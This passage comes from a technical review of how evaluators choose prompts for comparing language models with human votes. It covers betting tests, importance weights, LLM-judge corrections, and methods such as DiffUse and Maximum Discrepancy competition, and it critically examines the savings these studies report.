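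per vote, compared with 0.131 under plain sampling. The account has to grow by log 20, or about 3.0. That takes roughly 21 votes instead of 23. (The 2.63/δ² rule for a test of fixed size gives 42, but at a two-sided 5% level. With the threshold of 40 that matches it, the betting test needs about 26 votes, or 28 with plain sampling.)

Saving two votes out of 23 is not much. Most of the apparent saving from easy prompts comes from answering an easier question. If the evaluator used only the clearer prompt and left out the weights, the growth rate would be 0.368 and the test would finish in about eight votes, but the evaluator would learn only that people prefer A on that prompt.

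The formula for G also implies that, for a given win rate, G is largest when people are unanimous on every prompt, all preferring A on a share μ of the prompts and B on the rest. G then equals log(1 + 4δ²), which is at most 4δ², while plain sampling achieves at least 2δ². So even perfect guesses can at most halve the number of votes, as far as growth rates go. An evaluator with perfect guesses could calculate μ from them without any votes, but votes are still needed because nobody should trust the guesses that far.

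Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues derive a limit on the loss from imperfect guesses. In the two-prompt case, it guarantees some gain if the errors in the guesses have a standard deviation below about 9 percentage points. Guesses that are too high by the same amount for every prompt do no harm, because only the differences between prompts affect the sampling.

### The test on recorded votes

The experiments used the betting test as one step in ranking many models. A sorting algorithm picked two models to compare, the test determined the winner, and this repeated until all the models were ranked, without comparing every pair. To choose prompts, Gemini 3.6 Flash read the unjudged prompts and ten earlier results, but not the models' answers. It returned ten promising prompts with a guess at π(x) for each.

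The table shows how many of the recorded judgements the quicksort version used, first with random prompts and then with prompts the LLM chose.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Models ranked | Random prompts | Chosen prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | visitors to Arena | 46 | 13.4% | 9.7% |
| PPE | visitors to Arena | 19 | 27.1% | 21.8% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 17 | 11.9% | 6.8% |

The last column gives the paper's headline figure of 7–22%. The low end comes from labels that an AI model supplied, and the range on human votes is 10–22%. Sorting, early stopping and a rule that tolerates more errors on close pairs produce most of the saving, even with random prompts. Choosing prompts then removed another 28% of the votes on LMArena, 20% on PPE and 43% on UltraFeedback. When every comparison had the same 5% error tolerance, choosing prompts made almost no difference on human votes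 (15.6% against 15.0% on LMArena, and 28.4% against 29.7% on PPE).

Tolerating errors on close pairs makes sense for a whole ranking, because swapping two near-equal models hardly affects how well the order matches the votes. On LMArena, the quicksort order agreed with 61.0% of the preferences, compared with 62.6% for a Bradley–Terry ranking from all the votes and 50% for a random order. But a developer who wants to know whether a new model beats the old one is usually comparing a close pair, so the headline saving is misleading in that case.

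The researchers also tested the prompt choice on single pairs of models. The chosen prompts led to a verdict in fewer votes than random prompts in 57% of cases on LMArena, 57% on PPE and 59% on UltraFeedback. The LMArena figure has a standard error of seven points, so it is compatible with no advantage. Picking prompts where the two answers shared the least wording did worse than random on all three datasets, at 41–44%. In theory, any departure of q from p slows the accounts' growth by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and p, so it helps only if it leads to votes that favour one model. Choosing prompts by wording may fail to do this because two answers can use quite different words and still be equally good.

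The published settings are hard to reconcile with the theory. They give the ten shortlisted prompts 99.9% of the sampling probability. In a pool of 200 equally common prompts, each shortlisted prompt would then have an importance weight of about 0.05, every vote on one of them would shrink both accounts at least tenfold, and the test would practically never stop. The experiments presumably used some other weighting, perhaps relative to the shortlist. If so, the 5% guarantee applies to the shortlist and not to the target distribution. The simulations test the idea more cleanly. In them, choosing prompts saved about 27% of the votes, well below the limit of one half.

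### Why the two results are compatible

Lee proves that no division of the budget helps much in the worst case, while Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues prove that choosing prompts helps whenever preferences vary between prompts and the guesses are good enough. Following an LLM's guesses helps where they are right, but a worst-case guarantee covers only the losses where they are wrong. Lee's theorem also does not rule out constant-factor improvements, such as a saving of at most one half.

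The two tests also detect different things. Suppose half the prompts are coding and half are fiction, and A wins 90% of the time on coding and 10% on fiction. Lee's test should detect this, because it tests for a difference on any type of prompt. The betting test looks for a better overall win rate, and A's is exactly 50%. Lee's test suits a developer who wants to know where a new version behaves differently. The overall win rate matters more for choosing which of two models to release, and screening for large margins can mislead here, because the types it keeps may favour the model that loses on all the others.

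### Recovering the win rate on the target distribution

The betting test names a winner but doesn't say by how much it wins. For that, the evaluator can put the same importance weights into an average. If yᵢ is 1 when the person prefers A on prompt xᵢ and 0 otherwise, then

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,y_i$$

is right on average for the target distribution, whatever q is, so long as every prompt in the target distribution has some chance of selection.

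Suppose an evaluator is comparing models A and B on 1,000 prompts. On 200 of them the models give clearly different answers, and people prefer A's 80% of the time. On the other 800 the answers are similar and A wins half the time, so its true win rate is 56%. The evaluator favours prompts that show a contrast and collects 50 judgements on each group. A wins 40 in the first group and 25 in the second, for a raw win rate of 65%. To correct for the choice of prompts, each judgement is weighted by its group's share of the prompts divided by its share of the judgements. The weights are 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for the first group and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for the second, so the corrected estimate is (40 × 0.4 + 25 × 1.6)/100 = 56%.

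The correction removes the bias but adds noise. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 5.8 percentage points, compared with 5.0 for 100 judgements on random prompts. Most of the noise comes from the 800 prompts where votes could go either way, which got fewer judgements than random sampling would have given them.

Active testing means choosing which items to label so as to measure a fixed model precisely. One version samples prompts in proportion to √(π(1 − π)), which is largest where opinion is evenly divided. In this example it would put about 83 of the 100 judgements on the similar answers, for a standard error of 4.8 points, which is hardly better than random sampling. The betting test works best with the opposite choice of prompts, so, as expected, active testing did badly when Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues used it to find winners. It needed fewer votes than random prompts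 in only 12% of cases on LMArena and 38% on PPE. When it used the LLM's guesses instead of its own, the figures were 35% and 41%.

The result changes if people call the similar answers a tie instead of picking one at random. If a tie counts as half a vote, A's score is still 56%, but the 800 similar prompts now add no noise because every vote on them is the same. If the evaluator is confident of this and spends all 100 judgements on the other 200 prompts, the standard error falls to 0.8 points, against 2.2 for random sampling. The value of selected pairs for measuring a win rate therefore depends heavily on how people would have judged the pairs left out. A few judgements on those pairs, with ties allowed, would show which case applies.

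### Adding an LLM judge's labels

Another way to reduce noise is to add labels from an LLM judge. Human votes alone often leave rankings wide open. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, cite Arena's mathematics leaderboard from October 2026, where the uncertainty range for the top model ran from 1st place to 29th. A judge can label thousands of prompts for the price of a few human votes, but its labels may be biased. Prediction-powered inference uses the human votes to measure and remove that bias. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, write the estimate of an average as

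$$\hat\theta = H + \lambda\,(J' - J)$$

where H is the average of the human votes yᵢ on n prompts, J is the average of the judge's verdicts f(xᵢ) on the same prompts, and J′ is the average of its verdicts f(x̃ⱼ) on N further prompts that only the judge has labelled. The number λ sets how much the judge counts. With λ = 0 the estimate uses human votes alone, and λ = 1 is the original version of the method.

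Suppose people prefer A on 60 of 100 prompts. The judge prefers A on 57 of those prompts, but on only 52% of 10,000 others. According to the judge, A therefore does 5 points better on the 100 prompts than on prompts in general. With λ = 1, subtracting this difference lowers the estimate from 60% to 55%. If the judge always favoured A by the same amount, that bias would not affect the estimate, because it would appear in both of the judge's averages and cancel.

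How much this helps depends on how often the judge agrees with the person who voted. The table assumes two evenly matched models, a judge that favours neither, and an unlimited supply of judge labels. It shows how many human votes alone would be equivalent to 100 human votes plus the judge's labels.

| Agreement with voters | λ = 1 | Best λ | Error-rate correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 71 | 110 | 10 |
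| 75% | 100 | 133 | 33 |
| 85% | 167 | 196 | 96 |
| 90% | 250 | 278 | 178 |

With λ = 1, a judge that agrees with people less than 75% of the time makes the estimate worse. The best λ is the covariance between votes and verdicts divided by the variance of the verdicts. It avoids this problem because it shrinks towards zero as the judge gets less informative, but the gain from a mediocre judge is still modest. Individual voters are also hard to predict. If people split 70–30 on every prompt, no judge can agree with more than 70% of them.

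The last column is for a method from Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (this is Chungpa Lee, not the author of the allocation theorems). They use the human votes only to estimate two error rates: how often the judge sides with people who prefer A, q₁, and how often it sides with people who prefer B, q₀. If the judge prefers A on a share p̂ of all the prompts, the corrected win rate is

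$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

For this to beat plain human votes, a judge with equal error rates has to agree with people more than about 85% of the time. Lee and colleagues checked seven judges on Arena comparisons involving Alpaca-13B, and none met this threshold, although the stronger ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on the easier AlpacaEval benchmark. Judge labels may still be useful on Arena. In the table, the best-λ column is always 100 higher than the last column, because it combines the judge-based estimate with the human votes, which the error-rate method uses only for calibration.

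Judges are rarely equally good on all prompts, and Xu and Sun show that a judge's good and bad predictions can cancel out. In their example, the predictions rise with the true value on half the data and fall on the other half. The overall correlation is zero, so the best λ is zero and the predictions contribute nothing. Using the predictions only on the half where they rise cuts the variance by up to 16%. For preferences, this might mean using a judge's predictions on coding but not on fiction.

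Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate a model's failure rate instead of a win rate. They keep the judge's error rates within a range that the human labels make plausible, which adds a little bias but reduces noise. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%. Applying the method separately at different levels of the judge's confidence lowered the error by up to about 30% relative to the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

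### Judge labels on chosen prompts

Contrastive sets raise a further problem, because prediction-powered inference assumes that the prompts with human votes resemble the rest. In the example of 1,000 prompts with 50 judgements on each group, a judge that agrees with people 80% of the time, whichever model they prefer, would choose A on 59% of the judged prompts and 53.6% of all prompts. With λ = 1 and no weights, the estimate is 65% + 53.6% − 59% = 59.6%, but the true figure is 56%, so the judge's labels have removed only part of the selection bias.

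Lee and colleagues point out this weakness, and their own formula does give 56% here. But the formula assumes the judge has the same error rates on the chosen prompts as on the others, which is doubtful for selected pairs. If people pick at random between similar answers, no judge can match more than half of their votes on those prompts, however well it does on the contrasting ones.

Importance weights are a safer remedy because the evaluator set the sampling probabilities and therefore knows them. They fit into the prediction-powered estimate like this:

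$$\hat\mu = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde x_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\bigl[y_i - \lambda f(x_i)\bigr]$$

The first term is the judge's average over the target distribution, and the second corrects it with weighted human votes. The weights now multiply only the judge's prediction errors, so a good judge also reduces the noise the weights add.

Sargent and colleagues use an estimate of this form for leaderboards where the platform chooses which models to compare, and weight each vote by the inverse of the probability of choosing its pair of models. They tested it on real prompts, answers and judge scores for ten models. With 10,000 votes concentrated on the leading models, adding the judge scores lowered the mean squared error of the models' scores by 36%. In a separate test, the share of trials in which the best model was correctly certified rose from 52%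 to 74%.

Without the weights, intervals that should have covered the truth 90% of the time did so in as few as 40% of trials with human votes alone, and in no trials with a standard prediction-powered method. With the weights, coverage was 88%.

The "human" votes in these trials came from a reward model, with the higher-scoring answer winning unless the two scores were close enough to count as a tie. Real people are less consistent, so the gains on real votes are likely to be smaller. The gains can shrink quickly, as Sargent and colleagues found in a fully synthetic experiment that used the judge to cut the cost of running expensive models while keeping the precision of the estimates. A judge given the true preference probabilities saved 53% of the cost, an even blend of that judge and an uninformative one saved 14%, and the uninformative judge saved almost nothing.

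## Trials of methods that select pairs on which models differ

To build a set of selected pairs, an evaluator has to find the informative prompts before anyone votes. Most published rules for finding them start from the models' answers, on the assumption that people have clearer preferences between answers that differ a lot. Many trials of these rules have involved no new votes. Researchers take a fully labelled dataset, hide the labels, and reveal only those for the prompts that the rule selects. They then count how many labels they have to reveal to identify the model that wins on the whole dataset.

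### DiffUse

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Label-Efficient Model Selection for Text Generation*, propose a rule called DiffUse for finding the better of two models.

1. Both models answer every prompt in a test set.
2. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. For each prompt, the evaluator subtracts one answer's vector from the other's. The length of this difference vector reflects how much the answers differ, and its direction reflects in what way.
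4. A clustering algorithm groups similar difference vectors, forming as many clusters as there are labels in the budget.
5. The evaluator gets a label for one prompt per cluster, the one nearest the cluster's centre, and picks the model that wins more of these labels.

The trial used stored answers from 37 models, which make 666 pairs of models, on two summarisation tasks and four question-answering tasks. An automatic metric took the place of human judges. It compared each answer with a reference text written by a person, and the answer with the higher score counted as preferred. The researchers list the use of a metric instead of people as a limitation.

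DiffUse also has a version with a stopping rule. It begins with five clusters. If the result is still unclear, the evaluator splits a cluster in two, drops its old label and gets a new one for each half. The process ends after 200 labels, or earlier if there would be less than a 20% chance of seeing the leader's number of wins if it won exactly half the prompts. The table compares this version with randomly chosen prompts under the same stopping rule. A verdict is wrong if the chosen model loses on the full test set.

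| Task | Labels, random | Labels, DiffUse | Saving | Wrong verdicts, random | Wrong verdicts, DiffUse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail (news summaries) | 22 | 16 | 29% | 16.8% | 12.0% |
| XSum (news summaries) | 59 | 44 | 25% | 6.1% | 6.9% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 119 | 29 | 76% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| NaturalQuestions, with a source page | 161 | 85 | 47% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| QuAC (questions in a dialogue) | 129 | 87 | 33% | 4.4% | 7.8% |
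| NaturalQuestions, from memory | 192 | 189 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The paper's headline figure, a reduction of up to 75% in the number of labels, comes from NarrativeQA alone. Across all six tasks, the number fell by about a third. DiffUse gave more wrong verdicts than random selection on five of the tasks, partly because it gave more verdicts. On NarrativeQA it reached a verdict for 94% of the model pairs, compared with 44% for random selection. When it picked the wrong model there, the two models were on average only 6 points apart.

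Much of the NarrativeQA saving probably comes from the stopping rule, which counts a tie as a loss for the leader. Suppose model A wins on 45% of prompts, model B wins on 15%, and the rest are ties. Detecting A's lead would take 42 decisive judgements by the sample-size formula, or about 70 judgements including ties. But A wins fewer than half of all prompts, so labelling continues to the 200-label limit unless A has a lucky start. This affects random sampling more than DiffUse, which puts pairs of identical answers into a single cluster and so labels very few of them. This would explain why random sampling needed 22 labels on CNN/DailyMail but 119 on NarrativeQA, even though the average gap between models was similar (27 and 31 points). A stopping rule that ignored ties would have made random sampling look better.

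On NaturalQuestions, with models answering from memory, DiffUse saved almost no labelling. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues attribute this to small gaps between the models, but the average gap was just as small on QuAC, where DiffUse saved a third of the labelling. Another possible reason is that two models that don't know an answer often guess differently. Their answers are then far apart but both wrong, so the label is a tie.

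### Why DiffUse exaggerates the winner's lead

DiffUse is better at identifying the better of two models than at measuring how much better it is. When two answers are nearly the same, their difference vector is close to zero, so prompts that produce such answers are grouped together. This cluster often contains more than half the test set, but it gets one label, like any other cluster. Most labels therefore go to prompts on which the answers differ greatly. The better model wins more often on these prompts, which makes it easier to identify but exaggerates its lead. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest that it wins more often there because a weaker model sometimes writes a slightly better answer, but seldom a much better one.

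In a hypothetical example, models A and B answer 900 prompts, and ten of the prompts are labelled. The models give similar answers to 450 prompts, which form one cluster, and A wins half the time on these. The other 450 fall into nine clusters of 50, and A wins 70% of the time in each, so its true win rate is 60%. DiffUse labels one prompt from each cluster, which gives A an average win rate of 68% and overstates its lead as 36 points instead of 20. But DiffUse has an 88% chance of identifying the better model, compared with 73% for random selection, if a coin toss decides five–five ties.

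An evaluator could remove the bias with importance weighting, by drawing a random prompt from each cluster and weighting its label by the cluster's size. With so few labels, the one from the big cluster would count for half of the estimate, and the standard error would be 26 percentage points, compared with 15 for ten random prompts. The bias also shrinks as the number of labels grows, and it disappears once every prompt has one. Until then, DiffUse can help a developer decide which of two versions to release, but the 68% is too biased to include in a report on the new version.

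Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also tried skipping the clustering and labelling the prompts with the longest difference vectors. This did worse than clustering, and the results varied from task to task. Their explanation is that the longest vectors include outliers and don't represent the range of ways in which the models differ. For example, if the ten most different pairs of answers are all poems, ten votes show only which model writes better poems, and that model may be worse at everything else. The researchers also tried selecting for variety alone, by clustering the prompts themselves and ignoring the answers, but this was not consistently better than random sampling.

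### Finding the best of many models

A developer choosing among thirty models could run DiffUse on every pair, but most of those comparisons would be between models with no chance of being the best. Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, describe Select-LLM, which concentrates on the contenders. It keeps a running probability P_j that model j is the best, starting with equal probabilities. At each step the evaluator chooses the prompt q with the smallest value of

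$$\sum_j \sum_k P_j\,P_k\; s\bigl(f_j(q), f_k(q)\bigr)$$

where f_j(q) is model j's answer and s measures how similar two answers are. A person then writes or supplies the correct answer r, and each P_j is multiplied by exp(s(r, f_j(q))/τ) and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Models whose answers resemble r gain probability, and a smaller τ makes each label count for more.

The sum comes from expected information gain, or how much a label should reduce uncertainty about which model is best. Calculating this exactly would require considering every possible correct answer, so Durmazkeser and colleagues use a series of approximations, and the result depends only on how similar the models' answers are to each other.

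Suppose Select-LLM is comparing three models. On the first prompt, A and B give the same answer and C gives a different one. On the second, A and C agree and B differs. If s is 1 for identical answers and 0 for different ones, both prompts score 0.56 at the start. Once A and B each have a probability of 0.45 and C has 0.10, the first prompt scores 0.82 and the second 0.51. Select-LLM then picks the second prompt, which scores lower because it separates the two leading models.

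With only two models, the probabilities don't affect the choice, so the rule simply picks the prompt with the least similar answers. This is essentially the shortcut that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found did worse than clustering. Any advantage of Select-LLM must therefore come from tracking which of several models are still in contention.

Durmazkeser and colleagues tested the rule on stored answers from 156 models across 23 datasets, including mathematics, translation and image captioning. They counted the labels needed to identify the best model in all of 1,000 random draws of prompts. Depending on the dataset, Select-LLM needed 14.9% to 81.8% fewer labels than the strongest competing method. The standard is demanding because one unlucky draw can determine the count. It also measures performance at the end of the process, when a method has already used many labels.

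Select-LLM's advantage is less consistent when there are few labels. The researchers also measured how far the chosen model fell short of the best one in bad draws, at the 95th percentile. When Select-LLM had enough labels to pick the best model in 70% of draws, its shortfall was the smallest or tied for smallest on only 10 of the 23 datasets. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its shortfall was 14.4%, compared with 2.4% for random prompts. A developer who can collect only a few labels might reasonably prefer random prompts there.

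The trial did not include preference judgements, and these savings also don't carry over to them directly, because one reference answer can be used to score every model, while a vote compares only two. With thirty models, a single prompt could need dozens of votes to give the same information.

### Selection tested on human ratings

Stored human ratings provide a more realistic test. *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?* (Zouhar, Cui and Sachan, 2025) used ratings from WMT, a yearly competition in which people score the output of many translation systems. The ratings are scores for single translations, not choices between two.

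Each rule in the study gives every source text a value and takes the texts with the highest values until the budget runs out. Four of the rules are simple to state, as the table shows. The fifth uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to predict the score of a system with ability θ on a given text as

$$\hat r = \frac{c}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here b is the text's difficulty, c is the highest score possible on it, and a is its discriminability. When a is large, a small difference in ability produces a large difference in score. The rule picks texts with a large product of a and b, meaning hard texts that separate the systems sharply. All the rules except output diversity rely on an automatic metric's scores for the translations.

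The last two columns give the number of texts needed to match the accuracy of a random selection, as a share of that selection's size. The summarisation data cover 17 models and 100 articles.

| Rule | Texts with the highest value | Translation | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric consistency | the metric ranks the systems as it does overall | 71% | 71% |
| Output diversity | the systems' outputs are least alike | 77% | 89% |
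| Metric variance | the metric's scores vary most between systems | 81% | 83% |
| Metric average | the metric's scores are lowest | 85% | 74% |
| Item response theory | hard, and separate systems sharply | 87% | 100% |

Only metric consistency reaches the paper's headline figure of about 70%. The abstract gives this figure relative to the entire dataset, but the paper calculates it relative to a random subset, so the 30% reduction is in the size of the sample an evaluator would otherwise have drawn.

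Metric consistency has a stronger winner bias than DiffUse because it deliberately picks texts on which the metric's top-ranked systems do well. People then rate these texts. This works if the metric ranks the systems roughly correctly. If it overrates one system, the selected texts will tend to favour that system too. Zouhar and colleagues found that the quality of the metric matters a good deal. Their main results use MetricX-23, which its developers trained on earlier human ratings, so part of the saving comes from labels that someone has already paid for. With older metrics that only match strings of characters or words, selection did no better than random, and sometimes worse.

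Output diversity worked without clustering for Zouhar and colleagues, who report that extra steps to avoid similar texts didn't help. This seems to conflict with the results for DiffUse without its clusters. The results probably differ because Zouhar and colleagues averaged similarity over many systems and selected between 5% and 50% of the texts. A few odd outputs matter much less in a selection of that size than among ten labels.

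The number of texts is also an incomplete measure of annotation time. Some texts took annotators less than ten seconds and others more than three minutes, and texts that were hard for systems tended to take people longer. When Zouhar and colleagues fixed the estimated annotation time instead of the number of texts, favouring short texts raised the accuracy of random selection from 91.6% to 93.9%. The best rule in the table had reached 93.3% with a fixed number of texts. Combining the rules with favouring short texts gave 94.4–94.8%, less than a percentage point above random selection that also favoured short texts. The effect could be larger for preference judgements, because a rater has to read two answers each time.

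An evaluator may also want to choose prompts before running any models. Zouhar and colleagues trained a predictor to estimate output diversity from the source text alone. Selecting texts with this predictor required 79% as many texts as random selection, compared with 77% when using the real outputs. They warn against choosing texts by difficulty in this situation. If the evaluator finds the hard texts by running a few models and then includes those models in the comparison, the test is biased against them because its texts were chosen from the ones they did badly on.

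### Ranking prompts by divergence

Trials in which people cast new votes on selected pairs are fewer and smaller. Boubdir and colleagues collected judgements on four pairs of models with between 3 and 12 billion parameters. They ranked the prompts by how much the two models diverged and counted ties at the top of the ranking. Their main measure was

$$KL = \sum_i p_i^A \log \frac{p_i^A}{p_i^B}$$

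where p_i^A is the probability that model A gave to the i-th token (a word or part of a word) of its own answer, after scaling so that the values for each answer add up to one. They also tried cross-entropy, −Σ p_i^A log p_i^B. Neither measure uses the words themselves. If one model answers "yes" and the other answers "no" with the same confidence, the divergence is zero. The measures also need token probabilities, which some commercial models don't reveal.

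The next table shows how the number of ties changed in the top fifth of the ranking, relative to a random order. (For a fourth pair, MPT and Falcon, ties also fell most in the top fifth.)

| Models | KL divergence | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, larger and smaller version | −54.6% | −51.2% |
| Dolly, larger and smaller version | −22.4% | −6.8% |
| Flan-T5 and Dolly | +1.4% | −9.9% |

The headline figure of 54% is thus the best of several results, one of which is slightly worse than random. Boubdir and colleagues explain that models from different families produce fewer ties to begin with, which leaves less to gain. That may be true, but they also used a wider band to define ties between models from the same family. They averaged the votes of up to ten annotators and called a result a tie if it was within 0.2 of even for models from the same family, but within 0.1 for models from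 different families, which alone would produce more ties within families.

Cutting the tie rate by 54.6% reduces the number of judgements needed by a smaller percentage. If 40% of judgements on random prompts are ties, it takes about 167 judgements to collect 100 decisive ones. With the lower tie rate, it takes about 122, which is 27% fewer. If only 20% are ties, the reduction is 12%.

The researchers also report that their ordering found the right winner early, while a random order kept switching between the two models. This is plausible for Flan-T5, since the larger version finished 65 Elo points ahead. For Dolly, the winner they treat as right is the smaller version, which finished 5.6 points ahead. That lead corresponds to a win rate of 50.8%, and confirming it would require about 40,000 decisive judgements. The published error of about 2 points per score doesn't show that the lead is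 real, because it comes from shuffling the same votes into different orders and leaves out the variation due to the choice of prompts and annotators. The lead that the ordering found early for Dolly may therefore be noise.

Boubdir and colleagues intend the ranking to be used for choosing which prompts to evaluate first on a limited budget, not which to discard. They acknowledge that it under-represents prompts on which both models do well or both do badly.

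### Maximum Discrepancy competition

The largest of the human trials ranked eight models instead of comparing two. In a Maximum Discrepancy competition, a method that came from research on image quality, the evaluator looks for inputs on which two models disagree as much as possible, so that at least one of them is likely to be wrong. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition*, adapted it to language models. They had a language model rewrite prompts from existing benchmarks into 30,000 new ones for each of four areas: science, mathematics, writing and coding. For each pair of models, they then chose prompts one at a time, each time taking the prompt x with the lowest value of

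$$M\bigl(f_i(x), f_j(x)\bigr) + \lambda\,M(x, I)$$

The first term is the similarity between the two models' answers. The second, weighted by λ, is the similarity between the prompt and the set I of prompts already chosen.

The second term makes the selected prompts more varied, as clustering does in DiffUse. Without it, four of the ten writing prompts for one comparison were about poetry. With it, nearly every prompt was a different kind of task. Feng and colleagues also tried the KL ranking from Boubdir and colleagues on the same pool, and nine of its top ten prompts were about poetry. This directly supports the idea that the most extreme differences tend to be of one kind.

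Eight models make 28 pairs, so ten prompts per pair gave 280 comparisons in each area. Thirteen postgraduates with a computing background chose the better answer or declared a tie. GPT-4-Turbo ranked first overall, Gemini-Pro second and Vicuna-13B last.

As evidence for the method, Feng and colleagues first compare their overall ranking of models with existing leaderboards. It matched Chatbot Arena's for the top five models and differed only in the order of the last three, a rank correlation of 0.93. The correlation with AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses an LLM judge, was 0.90. But the models varied widely in ability, from GPT-4-Turbo down to much smaller open models, and any sensible method should have put them in about this order. There is also no overall ranking from random prompts to compare with, so the agreement isn't evidence that choosing prompts helped.

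The second piece of evidence does include such a comparison. For mathematics, the researchers used the ranking by GSM8K accuracy as the "golden" ranking and told the judges to put correctness first. They then repeated the study for seven models with four ways of choosing prompts. The table gives each model's rank under each method.

| Model | GSM8K accuracy | Maximum Discrepancy | KL divergence | Cross-entropy | Random |
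|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 92.7% | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 77.3% | 2 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 74.9% | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 72.3% | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen-14B-Chat | 60.1% | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| WizardLM-13B | 13.5% | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Vicuna-13B | 11.3% | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Maximum Discrepancy did best, reversing only the last two models. But each column appears to come from a single run of ten prompts per pair, and three of the models are within five points of each other, so a second random draw might have ordered those three correctly.

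The results in the random column are also suspiciously weak. If people judge by correctness alone and call it a tie when both models are right or both are wrong, GPT-4-Turbo should lead WizardLM by about 370 points on the chess scale, given their accuracies. It led by 355 under Maximum Discrepancy but by only 41 with random prompts. The rewritten problems may have been so hard that both models usually failed, in which case avoiding ties helped a lot. Otherwise, something else went wrong in the random run. Feng and colleagues don't discuss this gap, which makes the table hard to interpret.

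They also report that the rankings hardly changed with eight prompts per pair instead of ten. The eight prompts were among the ten, so the two rankings were bound to agree, as with the news summaries that Shaib and colleagues studied.

The writing results show how a selection rule can change what votes measure. GPT-4-Turbo came first with answers averaging 455 words, and ChatGLM3-6B came last with an average of 221. Feng and colleagues noticed that most of the selected prompts were open-ended, such as a request for a short story, and that judges preferred long, detailed answers. One would expect answers to open-ended prompts to differ most, since almost any reply is acceptable. A rule that selects for different answers will therefore favour prompts on which length is an advantage and leave out those on which it isn't, such as requests for a two-line email. GPT-4-Turbo was probably the better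 writer anyway, and the selected pairs can't show whether it won votes for the length of its answers or for their quality.

Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, applied the idea to reward models. For reward models A and B, they looked for the responses a₁ and a₂ to one prompt that maximise

$$\bigl|\,[s_A(a_1) - s_A(a_2)] - [s_B(a_1) - s_B(a_2)]\,\bigr|$$

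where s is a model's score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Ten reward models gave 45 pairs and 450 selected comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4 acted as the judge, and on 200 comparisons it agreed 94.5% of the time with the majority verdict of three researchers. That is very high for preference data. A majority of three is less noisy than a single vote, but the figure also suggests that the rule finds pairs with a clear answer.

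Luo and colleagues repeated the procedure five times with new prompts, which gives a better comparison with random selection than a single run does. The selected pairs produced nearly the same ranking each time, while the rankings from random pairs varied. This stability is useful, but a rule that always picks the same unusual kind of pair would also produce it. The ranking differed considerably from that of RewardBench 2. The model in last place, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, did much better on that benchmark but agreed with the judge on only 24.9% of its selected pairs. The ten agreement rates average 50%, as one would expect if nearly every selected pair is a discordant item, so the low rate doesn't mean that the model is wrong three times out of four in ordinary use.

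The rescaling may affect the ranking too. One extremely low score pushes all of a model's other scores close together. The largest disagreements then come from its opponent's most confident judgements, which are probably also the opponent's most reliable ones. The paper's claim of 95.5% fewer labels compares 450 labels with labelling all 10,000 possible pairs, which is more than anyone would need to rank ten reward models.

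### How the savings fit with the theory

Savings of 76% or 82% don't contradict Lee's theorem, which rules out guaranteed savings beyond a constant factor when an evaluator doesn't know where a lead lies. The main reason is that the evaluators in these trials had the models' answers, and sometimes a metric trained on human ratings, and on most of the tasks these gave a fair indication of where the better model would win. Also, even 82% is a factor of between five and six, which may be within the theorem's constant.

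Choosing prompts can at most halve the number of votes the betting test needs, but in that test people always choose a side and the evaluator corrects for the selection. DiffUse, which makes no such correction, can save more votes as long as the model that wins when the answers are very different also wins overall. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues state that it comes with no guarantee for any particular comparison.

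It isn't hard to construct a case where DiffUse fails. Suppose that, on the same 900 prompts, A wins 60% of the time where the answers differ a lot and only 30% where they are similar. A's overall win rate is 45%, so B is better. With ten labels, DiffUse wrongly selects A about 67% of the time, compared with 38% when the prompts are chosen at random.

Savings have also been smaller where the labels came from people, whose votes are noisier than labels from a metric. Zouhar and colleagues needed 13–29% fewer translation ratings, depending on the selection rule. Boubdir and colleagues' results ranged from 55% fewer ties to slightly more. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tried selecting the pairs with the least shared wording from recorded Arena votes and found no savings.

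All the rules that compare answers tend to miss small differences that matter. Changing "Antibiotics will not cure your cold" to "Antibiotics will cure your cold" turns good advice into bad, but the two answers share nearly all their words, and an embedding model would probably give them similar vectors. DiffUse would then put the prompt in the big cluster with the ties, and a Maximum Discrepancy competition would rank it near the bottom of 30,000 prompts. If one model often makes such errors and the other doesn't, their answers may look almost identical on the prompts where the first model is worse.

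## How minimal pairs are written and checked

Two models' answers rarely differ only by a missing "not", so an evaluator who wants to know how people respond to that difference can write the pair instead of searching for one.

### Contrast sets

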